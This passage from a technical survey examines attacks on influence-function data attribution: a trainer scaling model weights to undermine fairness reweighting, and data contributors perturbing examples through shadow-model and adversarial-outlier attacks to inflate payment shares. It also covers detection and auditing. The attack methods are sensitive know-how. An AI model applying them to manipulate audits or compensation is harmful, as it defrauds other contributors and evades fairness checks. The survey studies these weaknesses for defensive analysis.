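Example i enters the final training with weight 1 − wᵢ. The program finds the smallest total reduction in weight that should close the gap without raising the validation loss. First-order estimates become less accurate when many examples change at once, so Li and Liu add two constants, which they tune on the validation set. β allows part of the predicted gap to remain, and γ requires some predicted improvement in loss. If no weights satisfy the constraints, a second program narrows the gap as much as possible within a limit on the total reduction.

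Li and Liu prove that, under mild conditions and to first order, some set of reductions narrows the gap without raising the loss. The proof starts with weights on the training examples that may be negative, and adds the same constant to all of them until none is. This step requires the base model to be at its minimum, where the training gradients sum to zero and adding a constant therefore doesn't alter the predicted change in the gap or the loss. The gradients generally don't sum to zero at λθ̂, so the proof doesn't apply to a scaled base model.

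### Why the scores move

Write m = yθ̂ᵀx for an example's margin, which is positive when the honest model classifies it correctly. With the weights scaled, the logistic formula becomes

I(z, z_test) = −y_test y · σ(−λm_test) · σ(−λm) · x_testᵀ H_λ⁻¹ x.

As before, σ(−λm) is the probability of the wrong label. Suppose the honest model gets one training example right, with margin 2, and another wrong, with margin −1.

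| λ | Factor at margin 2 | Factor at margin −1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | nearly 1 | 500 million |

Scaling up a model's weights brings the influence scores of correctly classified training examples close to zero, unless the examples lie very close to the decision boundary. The scores contain a similar factor for test points, so misclassified test points also dominate. Scaling the weights down makes the scores depend very little on how well the model fits an example.

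Scaling the weights also changes the Hessian. In Koh and Liang's expression for logistic regression, each example contributes xxᵀ multiplied by σ(λθ̂ᵀx)σ(−λθ̂ᵀx). Between λ = 1 and λ = 10, this multiplier falls from 0.10 to 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the example with margin 2, and from 0.20 to about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the one with margin −1. The inverse Hessian therefore grows, by different amounts in different directions. A squared penalty on the weights limits this growth because its contribution to the Hessian does not shrink.

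Scaling a model's weights can change the order of the influence scores, because it changes different scores by different factors. In a model with a single feature, the Hessian is one number shared by every example, so it doesn't affect the order. Suppose θ̂ = 1 and two training examples with label +1 have x = 2 and x = 0.1. The size of each score is proportional to x · σ(−λx). At λ = 1 these values are 0.24 and 0.05, so the example at x = 2 has five times the influence. At λ = 10 they are 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.03, so the example at x = 0.1 is millions of times more influential.

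Yadav and colleagues describe the attack as working through the loss scores Uᵢ, but in the method of Li and Liu the fairness scores Fᵢ and the gap f also come from the base model, so a small λ may do damage through f. As λ approaches zero, every predicted probability in both groups approaches one half. If f uses those probabilities, the base model appears almost perfectly fair. With γ = 0, the linear program then has almost no gap to close and barely changes the training data.

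### Results on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS

Yadav and colleagues tested the attack on three standard tabular datasets. Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. In German Credit, the task is to classify people as good or bad credit risks, and in COMPAS, it is to predict whether defendants are arrested again within two years.

| Dataset | Groups | Training / validation / test examples | Positive labels in each group | β, γ |
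|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | men / women | 22,622 / 7,540 / 15,060 | 31.2% / 11.3% | 0.8, 0.3 |
| COMPAS | white / non-white | 3,700 / 1,234 / 1,233 | 60.9% / 51.8% | 0.3, 0.1 |
| German Credit | split at age 30 | 600 / 200 / 200 | 74.2% / 64.3% | 0.5, 0.0 |

The base models were logistic regressions with a squared penalty. Yadav and colleagues multiplied the models' weights by a range of values of λ, ran the reweighting on each scaled model, and trained the final models. An attack succeeded if the final model had a larger demographic parity gap than a final model produced from an honest base model, but similar accuracy, so that nobody would notice. On all three datasets, the attack made the final model considerably less fair, by up to 16 percentage points.

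An effect of 16 points is large. A perfect classifier would have a gap of about 20 points on Adult, 9 on COMPAS and 10 on German Credit, because the labels differ that much between the groups. But 16 points is the maximum over datasets and values of λ, and some datasets are much noisier than others. If the models predict positives at about the same rates as the labels, the standard error of a measured gap is at least 6 points with German Credit's 200 test examples, about 3 on COMPAS and under 1 on Adult. Comparing two models on the same people removes some of this noise.

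The comparison with an honestly reweighted model also does not show whether the attack leaves the gap wider than it was before any reweighting. If the gap only returns to that earlier level, the attack has cancelled the effect of reweighting. If the gap is wider, the reweighting itself has become harmful, which is a more serious failure.

The gap did not always change smoothly with λ. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the many steps in the process, including what they call a non-convex optimisation problem for the weights. Li and Liu's program is linear and therefore convex, but its solutions can still jump because they usually lie at corners of the feasible region, and a slight change in the scores can make a different corner the best one. Switching to the second program can cause another jump. Yadav and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one value of λ that works. But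 to find it, the attacker has to simulate the reweighting and retraining, or guess.

Some of the damage may arise because Yadav and colleagues kept the values of β and γ that Li and Liu had chosen with honest base models. Li and Liu chose them by checking the retrained model's fairness and accuracy on the validation set. Someone who repeated that step with the scaled base model would see the larger gap and could adjust the constants, or at least become suspicious. It is unknown how much of the 16 points would remain after retuning.

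It is also unclear why anyone using logistic regression would accept a base model from an untrusted party. They must train a final model on the same data anyway, and a second training run takes little compute. Outsourcing the base model makes more sense for large networks, which take much more compute to train.

### Scaling the last layer of a network

A network classifier's final layer computes W h(x) + b, where h(x) is the output of the layers below. Multiplying both W and b by a positive λ multiplies every class's output by λ, so the same class still has the highest output. The trainer can therefore change influence scores this way without changing the predicted classes in any network classifier, whether or not its training loss is convex. The trainer has to scale b too, since scaling W alone can change which class has the highest output.

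Machine-learning engineers already use the same operation, called temperature scaling, with temperature 1/λ, to adjust how confident a trained network is. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves that it is the only linear scaling of the outputs that preserves accuracy. However, the change stays hidden only if users rely solely on the predicted class. A lender who approves applicants above a predicted probability of 0.8 would make different decisions after scaling, because scaling preserves decisions only when the threshold is one half.

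Li and Liu applied their method to two-layer networks on Adult and COMPAS. They computed influence only for the last layer and retrained only that layer, to keep the problem convex. The scaling argument then holds with h(x) in place of x, so the scores should change in the same way. Yadav and colleagues did not test this version.

When the scores cover all layers, λ has an additional effect. The gradient for an earlier layer passes through W and is multiplied by λ, while the gradient for W is not. In a plain product of a training gradient and a test gradient, the earlier layers' contribution is therefore multiplied by λ² relative to the last layer's. An exact inverse of the Gauss–Newton matrix would cancel this factor, but damping prevents full cancellation. The scores of a fully trained network should thus be at least as sensitive to λ as those of a logistic regression.

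There appears to be no published test of whether this also makes the final network less fair. It could be tested with *FairIF* (2022), which reweights training data for deep networks in two stages, choosing weights that equalise true positive and true negative rates between groups on a validation set. Another option is *IFFair* (2025), which reweights examples to reduce the difference in influence between groups and includes experiments on two networks and seven datasets. The test would involve scaling the last layer of the base network, recomputing the example weights and retraining. Each λ would need several random seeds, because Li and Liu saw variation between runs with networks, though not with logistic regression, and a single retrained network could look less fair by chance. The damage might well be smaller than in the tabular experiments, because a large network can fit the training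 data closely under many different weightings.

### Confidence and loss as evidence of scaling

Someone who looks only at predicted classes cannot detect scaling, but it changes the model's confidence and loss. Suppose three quarters of the training examples have margin 2 and the rest have margin −1. At λ = 1 the average loss is 0.42. At λ = 10 it is 2.5, and the model is at least 99.99% confident in every prediction, though a quarter of them are wrong. At λ = 0.1 the average loss is 0.63, and the model is never more than 55% confident. An auditor with some labelled data could detect a problem at either λ = 10 or λ = 0.1.

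An auditor who has the training data can also undo the attack. Along the line cθ̂, a strictly convex training loss has its minimum at c = 1, so multiplying the published weights by whichever constant gives the lowest loss recovers the honest model exactly. This requires a search over only one number, but it works only against pure scaling, so the auditor could still miss the targeted attack.

Both kinds of evidence are harder to use with deep networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the average confidence of a ResNet was well above its accuracy, while that of LeNet, an older and smaller network, matched it closely. A network that nobody has tampered with can therefore look as if it had been scaled up. The search over one constant can also fail. If a network classifies every training example correctly and has no penalty on its weights, scaling it up always lowers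 the training loss, so no constant is best. A developer may also have rescaled the outputs legitimately, to correct the confidence.

Deep networks can also be rescaled without changing their confidence or loss. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers two weight matrices that affect the output only through their product. Multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant changes the gradients but not the network's outputs. On a DistilBERT language model, this rescaling reversed the order of the attention heads when they were ranked by raw gradient scores.

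That experiment ranks parts of a model, but the same algebra applies to training examples. Take a small network with output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, where all four weights are 1. The product of a training gradient and a test gradient contains

(a₁² + b₁²) x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²) x₂x₂′,

so both features count equally, with a factor of 2. Changing a₁ to 10 and b₁ to 0.1 alters no output, but the first feature's factor rises to 100. Training examples that resemble the test example in that feature can now move to the top of the list.

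An exact inverse Hessian would cancel this change. But at a minimum of such a network, the Hessian has no inverse, so computing the scores requires damping, which prevents this cancellation. If the loss has no penalty on the weights, the rescaled network is still at a stationary point, so it would pass both a gradient check and any inspection of its confidence and loss.

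## How well influence scores predict retraining in convex models and in networks

The success rates of the targeted attack don't show whether the scores were accurate before the attack. To test this, researchers compute the scores, retrain without one or more examples, and compare the predicted change in test loss (−I/n for a single example) with the actual change. In regularised logistic regression, the two usually agree well. In networks, the agreement ranges from nearly perfect to none, depending on the network, which examples the researchers remove, and what they count as retraining.

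### Removal tests on convex models

Koh and Liang tested influence scores on a logistic regression with 7,840 weights, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in the test image's loss matched closely.

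Influence scores can predict retraining poorly even when the loss is convex. Koh and Liang also trained a linear support vector machine, a convex classifier whose loss is zero for examples classified by a wide enough margin and rises linearly for the others. The second derivative of this loss is zero on both sides of the kink where the loss starts to rise, so the Hessian contains no information about how close an example is to the kink. The influence scores considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. When the scores were computed with a slightly smoothed loss at the same weights, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95.

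Even with a smooth loss, an influence function ignores the curvature lost with the removed example, hence the estimate of −1.5 instead of −2 in the four-number example. A Newton step corrects for it. If T is the set of removed examples and H₋T is the Hessian of the summed loss over the remaining ones, the Newton estimate of the new parameters is

θ̂ + H₋T⁻¹ Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂), summed over the examples in T.

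An influence function uses the same formula as the Newton step, but with the Hessian of all the examples. For the four numbers, the Newton step divides −6 by 3 and gets the exact answer, −2. The influence function divides −6 by 4 and gets −1.5.

In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (accepted at ICML 2026), Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) work out how both errors grow for logistic regression with n examples and d normally distributed features, where d and the number of removed examples are well below √n. When one example is removed, the error in the parameters is of order d/n² for a Newton step and d^(3/2)/n² for an influence function, ignoring logarithmic factors. Removing one example typically moves the parameters by about √d/n, so the influence function's relative error is roughly d/n, or around 0.1% with 100 features and 100,000 examples. The four-number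 example fits this pattern, since it has a single parameter and its shortfall was 1/n.

Newton steps are rarely used on large models because each removed set needs its own inverse Hessian. They may not be worth the extra computation for ranking single examples, since an error that shrinks every score by a similar fraction doesn't change the order. Such an error matters more when a payment is proportional to the score.

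Influence scores also depend on which effect they are meant to predict. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and computed several kinds of effect exactly. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of giving them extra weight. The ranking by the effect of one gradient step was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by the inverse-Hessian formula. Measuring the effect on the model's raw output for a class, instead of on the loss for the test image, also changed the order. If a contract pays by "influence" without specifying the calculation, a developer could therefore choose a convenient ranking without changing the model, even if the model is convex.

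### Early tests on networks

Koh and Liang repeated their removal test on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the MNIST training data. The formula's two main assumptions are that training has converged and that the Hessian is positive definite, and neither held. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added a damping term of 0.01. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But they removed only the 100 most influential examples, and they continued from the trained weights for 30,000 steps instead of retraining from scratch.

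Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested larger networks and found much weaker agreement. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time and again retrained from the trained weights. The table lists the networks roughly from shallowest to deepest and gives the rank correlations for those trained with weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights.

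| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With 40 images, a rank correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.16, so differences between neighbouring rows could easily be noise. The decline from the smallest network to the largest is clearer. Removing weight decay had mixed effects. For the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.09 in LeNet but rose from 0.42 to 0.69 in ResNet18.

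Approximating the inverse Hessian explains only some of the error. On Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, Basu and colleagues used a network small enough that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

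In the small convolutional network, scores predicted the effects of the most influential training images well but were much less accurate for images around the 30th percentile. An attacker who moves a mid-ranked image to the top of a network's ranking would therefore start with a score that was probably unreliable and displace images whose scores were more reliable.

The largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images. The correlation between influence scores and retraining results was below 0.15 for both test images, but the retraining was noisy. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs on all the data, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Changes like these can easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

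### Five sources of error

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that influence functions in networks are fairly accurate estimates of a quantity other than the effect of full retraining. They change full retraining one step at a time until it becomes the influence formula, and at each step they measure how far the network's outputs on the training set move. The distances below are averages over 20 random removals and are comparable only within a column.

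| Source of error | Change to the procedure | Logistic regression | ResNet-20 on MNIST | Small transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | Start from the trained weights | 0.000 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Proximity | Penalise distance from those weights | 0.000 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence | Use a loss that those weights already minimise | 0.000 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearisation | Replace the network and loss with local approximations | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
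| Solver | Approximate the inverse-Hessian product | 0.000 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

The warm-start gap is the one most directly due to non-convexity, because a network's starting point affects which of its many minima it reaches. The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the diagonal of the Hessian has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² to the retraining loss, which keeps the new weights θ close to the trained weights θˢ.

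The non-convergence gap can arise in a convex model too if training stops early. Continuing to train without an example then mostly shows the effect of more training. To remove this effect, Bae and colleagues replace the training loss with one that penalises changes in the network's predictions. The result, which they call the proximal Bregman response function, minimises

(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

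Here f gives the network's outputs and z is the removed example. D is a Bregman divergence, which is zero when the new outputs equal the old ones and positive when they differ enough to affect the loss. With cross-entropy loss, the first term amounts to training on the network's own predictions instead of the labels.

On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared influence scores with all three kinds of retraining for five networks. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from the original starting point, from −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining from the trained weights, and from 0.81 to 0.99 for the modified retraining. With 20 removals, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.23, so most of the low correlations are indistinguishable from zero. Random examples are a harder test than the most influential ones, which partly explains why these correlations are lower than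 those of Koh and Liang. The size of the warm-start gap is less settled, since Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch and from the trained weights gave similar results.

The modified question may be good enough for many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is a poor safeguard against tampering because the modified loss is lowest at θˢ, whatever θˢ is. If a trainer altered the weights to promote an example, the new scores could agree very well with modified retraining from those altered weights, and an auditor who validated the scores this way would not detect the tampering.

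*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related test for people who have only the final model. It judges scores against the results of training that model further, with adjustments and averaging. Influence functions sometimes approximated this standard less well than simpler gradient methods, though the simpler methods got worse as the further training went on. This standard, too, depends on the published weights, so it measures the sensitivity of an altered model and does not show what honest training would have produced.

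### Where retraining ends up

Part of the theory holds without convexity. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) prove that if the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, a small change in an example's weight moves that point to a nearby stationary point, in the direction given by the influence formula. Rubinstein and Hopkins have a similar result for Newton steps. The loss on the remaining data only has to be strongly convex near the endpoint of the step for there to be a local minimum close by.

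An influence score describes a solution near the trained model. In a convex model, that solution is the global minimum, so retraining has to end there. Retraining a network can end at a different solution, so even a score that is correct for the nearby solution may have little to do with the one retraining finds.

The Hessian condition is also hard to meet. In the ResNet experiments of Schioppa and colleagues, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5. The weight penalty was only around 10⁻⁴, so damping would have to exceed about 5 to make the Hessian positive definite. Most eigenvalues are close to zero, so that much damping would outweigh most of the curvature and bring the scores closer to plain products of gradients.

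Fixing all the randomness does not fully solve the problem. Schioppa and colleagues show that two runs with slightly different losses can drift apart during training until a first-order estimate no longer describes the difference. In their tests on ResNet and the language model BERT, influence scores predicted the effect of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, then became less accurate. They used this short-range accuracy to correct the models' wrong predictions by taking a few training steps on influential examples.

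### Influence changes during training

An example can help early in training and do harm later, as the four-number model shows. Suppose the model starts at θ = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.25. Giving the value 10 a little more weight changes every step, and differentiating through the steps shows how the current θ responds. The last column gives the resulting influence on the loss for the test value 2, where positive numbers mean harm.

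| Steps taken | θ | Change in θ per unit of extra weight | Influence on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | −2.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 4.13 | −1.03 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 5.16 | +1.61 |
| Converged | 4.00 | 6.00 | +12.00 |

At first θ is below 2, so the 10 pulls it in the right direction. After the third step θ is above 2, and the same pull does harm. The models after two and three steps both predict the test value well, with losses of 0.03 and 0.05, but the 10 counts as helpful after two steps and harmful after three.

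Training history doesn't affect influence scores in a strictly convex model trained to convergence. Developers usually stop training networks before convergence, and influence in a network can also change sign or peak sharply as the network moves from one stage of learning to another. In language models, the influence of one token on another changes with these stages. A developer could therefore save several checkpoints of similar quality and publish the one with the most convenient scores, without departing from ordinary training.

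### Randomness between training runs

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the variation between training runs from errors in attribution. If f is the retrained network's output and f̂ is a fixed prediction of it, then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better attribution method can reduce only the first term. The second term is the variation between training runs, which no function of the training data can predict. It is zero in a strictly convex model trained to convergence.

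Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the second term by fixing the initial parameters and the data order. They compute how the final output changes with each example's weight by differentiating backwards through every training step, as in the table above but for millions of parameters. The method needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training has converged. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

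MAGIC shows that accurate attribution is possible in non-convex models, but it requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data weights lead to well-behaved changes in the outcome. Many standard training procedures need modification to meet this requirement. Accuracy declines as the share of training data removed grows towards 20%. Each test point takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, though *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many test points at once. The evaluation removes hundreds of images together, so the correlations do not directly measure how accurately MAGIC ranks individual images.

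MAGIC appeals to an auditor mainly because its scores depend on the whole training run. If a trainer altered the weights afterwards, replaying the recorded run would not reproduce the altered weights. But the auditor would need the data order, the starting weights and every setting, and the trainer could still choose the seed.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues object to fixing the seed because deleting one example can shift all later examples into different batches, and small differences can then send training to another region of parameter space. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the other examples in their batches by setting the removed example's weight to zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead treat the retrained model as a random variable and define an example's influence as the change its removal causes in the distribution of outcomes, whether in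 the mean, the variance or the overall shape. An example that makes a prediction vary more between runs without changing its average would count as influential, though an ordinary influence score for the mean would miss it.

A link to ordinary influence functions can also be proved without assuming convexity. If training converges to a local minimum, and the loss and step sizes meet several conditions, the derivative through the training steps approaches the influence formula with a pseudoinverse, which ignores directions where the loss has no curvature. The derivative may also have a component in those flat directions, which depends on the history of the run. In generalised linear models such as logistic regression, this component is zero throughout training. The result helps explain why influence functions can be useful for networks, but it describes long training with shrinking steps,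 and most networks are not trained for nearly that long.

### Tests on language models in 2026

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influence scores find examples whose weights affect a model's behavior. They fine-tuned four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they doubled the weight of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples, or deleted them, changing 2.5% of the fine-tuning data at a time. They kept the data order fixed and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random examples.

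Changing the weights of training examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and examples selected by influence had little advantage over random ones. When other weights were tried, the size of the change still had no consistent relationship to its effect. This is a serious problem for payment schemes, because influence scores are meant to predict the effect of changing an example's weight.

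The scores still contained some information. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage refusal, behaviour changed in the intended direction, and much more than when they rewrote random examples. High scores seem to mark examples where new content would have a large effect, even though the original content may not have had one. However, the scores predicted the likelihood of a set of refusals, while the experiment counted actual refusals, and Li and colleagues show that such a difference in target can change a ranking.

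Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence scores lead back to the training sentences a model needed to get a test case right. They used models of the GPT-2 type, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and one without any of the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact, then picked test cases that only the first model got right. The top-scoring examples were relevant on average, but many did not contain the construction or fact. A rights holder's text could therefore be what a model needed and still rank below text that only resembles it.

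A high attack success rate is evidence that scores are easy to move, but it does not measure how much accurate information was lost. In a well-behaved logistic regression, an attacker who rearranges the scores replaces a roughly correct estimate of each example's effect with a wrong one. In the fine-tuned language models, an attacker could redirect payments just as effectively, but the payments already had little connection with the effect of removing data.

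### Checking a network that has not converged

The gradient check that detects tampering in a logistic regression also rejects, by a wide margin, networks that haven't been tampered with. Basu and colleagues measured a gradient norm of 20.18 in their ImageNet ResNet-50 and 15.89 in a standard pretrained version. If we ignore that the loss isn't convex and use a penalty constant of 10⁻⁴, Tan and colleagues' distance bound would be about 159,000 for a norm of 15.89, compared with less than 0.01 for their logistic regressions.

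Requiring developers to train for longer would not be a good solution, because they often stop early to prevent overfitting. Bae and colleagues trained their transformer for only ten epochs for this reason. A looser threshold would accept these networks, but it is unknown how far a trainer could rearrange the scores while staying below it. A trainer could also evade the threshold easily, because many networks normalise the outputs of their layers. Multiplying the weights just before a normalisation by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the data-loss gradient for those weights by 10.

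The auditor could retrain the model and compare rankings instead. With a strictly convex loss, a large disagreement means somebody deviated from the agreed training. With a network, the rankings differ even between two runs that follow the agreed training, so the auditor first needs several such runs to learn how much disagreement is normal. The auditor would miss any tampering that keeps the disagreement within that range.

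Measuring an example's actual effect is no easier. Suppose a test loss varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example changes its average by 0.001. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the auditor would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without. Removing a larger group of examples makes the effect easier to detect, but doesn't show how to divide the payment within the group.

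Randomness between runs already makes data-side attacks on networks harder, and averaging scores over several runs would also hamper a dishonest trainer. If an independent party trained ten networks and averaged their scores with the same formula, a trainer who could alter only one network would have to raise a target's score in that network by ten times the change they wanted in the average.

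## Perturbing contributed data, from logistic regression to a small language model

A data contributor can affect attribution scores only through the examples it submits, which it must choose before the developer trains the model. Wang et al. (ICLR 2025) designed two attacks under these constraints. They tested them on logistic regression and on several networks trained in full, so results for convex and non-convex models can be compared, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

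### Contributing twice

Both attacks assume that the developer collects data repeatedly, so the provider can use what it learned in one round to alter its contribution to the next. By then the provider may be able to query the current model, or may know roughly what the other data look like. Its changes have to be small, so that a picture of a seven still looks like a seven and keeps its label.

The provider wants a larger compensation share. If V is the set of test points and A the set of the provider's examples, the share is

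share(A) = (1 / k|V|) Σ |A ∩ Top-k(v)|, summed over the test points v in V.

A provider who owns 1% of the training data and does not manipulate it should get a share of about 0.01. The payments are meant for helpful examples, so a convenient score is s = −I, which is high when an example lowers the test loss.

The provider changes its data without knowing the other contributions to the coming round, the test points or the parameters of the retrained model, all of which affect the scores. A useful change therefore has to work for many possible models and test sets, whereas the dishonest trainer in the targeted attack could compute every score exactly.

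### The Shadow Attack

The Shadow Attack uses a technique from membership inference, where an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker trains imitation models on similar data and studies those instead of the real one.

A provider who knows the data distribution can do the same. It draws several training sets, trains an imitation model on each, and sets aside other examples as stand-ins for the developer's test points. For each of its own examples (x, y), it then looks for a small change δ to the input that raises

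(1/M) Σₘ Σᵥ ∇L(v, θₘ)ᵀ ∇L((x + δ, y), θₘ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ₁, …, θ_M are the parameters of the imitation models and v runs over the stand-in test points. The dot product is s with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix. It is positive when a small training step on the altered example would also lower the loss on v. Leaving out the Hessian saves the attacker a great deal of computation, and the hope is that a change that raises the dot products also raises the scores that the developer computes.

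For logistic regression, the dot product is

y_test y · σ(−m_test) · σ(−m) · x_testᵀx,

where m is the margin of the altered example and m_test that of the test point. The provider can raise it by making x more like test images of the same class, which increases x_testᵀx, or by making the example harder for the model, which increases σ(−m). These aims conflict to some extent, because an image that looks more typical of its class usually has a larger margin. The search has to find a compromise.

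With a strictly convex loss, the final parameters depend only on the data, so the gradients from a good imitation model nearly match those from the developer's model.

Separately trained networks are not guaranteed to reach the same weights, and even two that compute the same function may store their hidden units in a different order. However, reordering the units rearranges both gradients in the dot product in the same way, so the product doesn't change. The attack can therefore succeed without matching the developer's weights, as long as roughly the same examples have gradients that point in similar directions in the imitation networks and the real one.

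### The Outlier Attack

For the Outlier Attack, the provider only needs to submit inputs to the current model and see its predictions. It doesn't need similar data or imitation models. The provider alters each of its examples until the model assigns a low probability to the correct label, although a person would still choose that label. Attackers normally use such inputs, known as adversarial examples, to cause errors in a finished model, but here the provider submits them as training data.

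The attack exploits the tendency of many attribution methods to give outliers high scores. In logistic regression, this happens because the gradient is proportional to σ(−m), the probability the model gives to the wrong label, where m is the margin. For example, suppose an image has 784 pixels and a margin of 3, and the model's weights have an average absolute value of 0.05. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces it by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1, or about 3.9. The probability of the wrong label rises from about 0.05 to 0.7, and the gradient grows roughly fifteenfold, though each pixel changes only slightly. The score may grow by less, because the same change moves the image towards the other class and can reduce x_testᵀH⁻¹x.

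The provider cannot see the weights, so it has to find a suitable direction by trial and error. In a typical query attack, it makes a small change to the image, submits it and keeps the change if the probability of the correct label falls.

A larger gradient makes both positive and negative scores larger in magnitude, so the altered example may help some test points more and harm others more. This favors the attacker because the payment rule pays for places in the top k and deducts nothing for harm. An example that is among the most helpful for 5 of 100 test points and harmful for the other 95 earns five places, while one that helps every test point slightly may earn none. The attacker would lose much of this advantage if the developer added up the scores over all test points before paying.

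A provider could produce an outlier more easily by submitting a mislabelled image, but a developer who looked at it could see that the label was wrong. The image could also stand out in a check of self-influence, which researchers use to find bad labels and to measure how unstable an example's scores are. If the label is correct, the provider can at least argue that the example is difficult but legitimate.

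This plan may fail because the provider makes the example hard for the current model, while the developer computes the scores on the next one. The next model has trained on the altered example and may have learned to classify it. The other contributors' scores may also have changed.

### Why one altered example barely moves the other scores

Wang and colleagues prove that if a provider changes one of n training examples, the influence scores of all the others change by at most a constant divided by n, or O(1/n). The theorem assumes, among other things, that the parameters minimise the training loss and that the inverse Hessian is bounded. Under these assumptions, an attacker can focus on raising its own scores and ignore the effect on its competitors' scores.

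The argument is easiest to follow for a strongly convex loss, one whose curvature is at least some μ > 0 in every direction and everywhere. Replace example zⱼ with zⱼ′. At the old minimum θ̂, the gradients of the original examples cancelled, so the gradient of the new average loss is

(1/n) [∇L(zⱼ′, θ̂) − ∇L(zⱼ, θ̂)].

If no example's gradient is longer than B, this has length at most 2B/n. The distance to the new minimum is at most that length divided by μ, so the parameters move by at most 2B/(μn). Tan and colleagues' test for altered parameters relies on the same inequality.

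The Hessian moves by O(1/n) as well, since one of its n terms is new and the others change only because θ has moved slightly. For its inverse,

H′⁻¹ − H⁻¹ = −H′⁻¹ (H′ − H) H⁻¹.

Both inverses on the right have norm at most 1/μ, so the expression is also O(1/n). The gradients of the test point and the unaltered examples shift by a similar amount, and so do the scores of those examples. The altered example is an exception because the alteration changes its gradient directly.

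The difference is visible in a larger version of the four-number model, with 250 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10, a mean of 4, and a test value of 2. Each copy of 1 has s = 6, the highest helpfulness score. If the contributor of one copy of 1 submits −1 instead, the mean falls to 3.998. The altered example's score rises to 9.99, while no other score moves by more than about 0.01. In the original four-number model, the same change lowers the mean to 3.5. The altered example's score rises only from 6 to 6.75, and the score of the value 2 falls from 4 to 2.25.

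The bound gets weaker when a provider alters many examples. Changing m of them can move the parameters by up to 2Bm/(μn). This limit does not shrink as n grows if the provider holds the same fraction of the data. If all 250 contributors of the value 1 submitted −1, the mean would fall to 3.5, just as in the small model. For a provider with 1% of the data, the shift should usually be modest, but it can still reorder examples whose scores are close.

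The bound on parameter movement also implies that an altered example that was hard before retraining stays hard afterward. If the parameters move by only O(1/n), the model's prediction for that example also changes by only O(1/n). In a strongly convex model with many training examples, a few adversarial examples therefore cannot move the decision boundary enough for the model to fit them.

### Which assumptions networks meet

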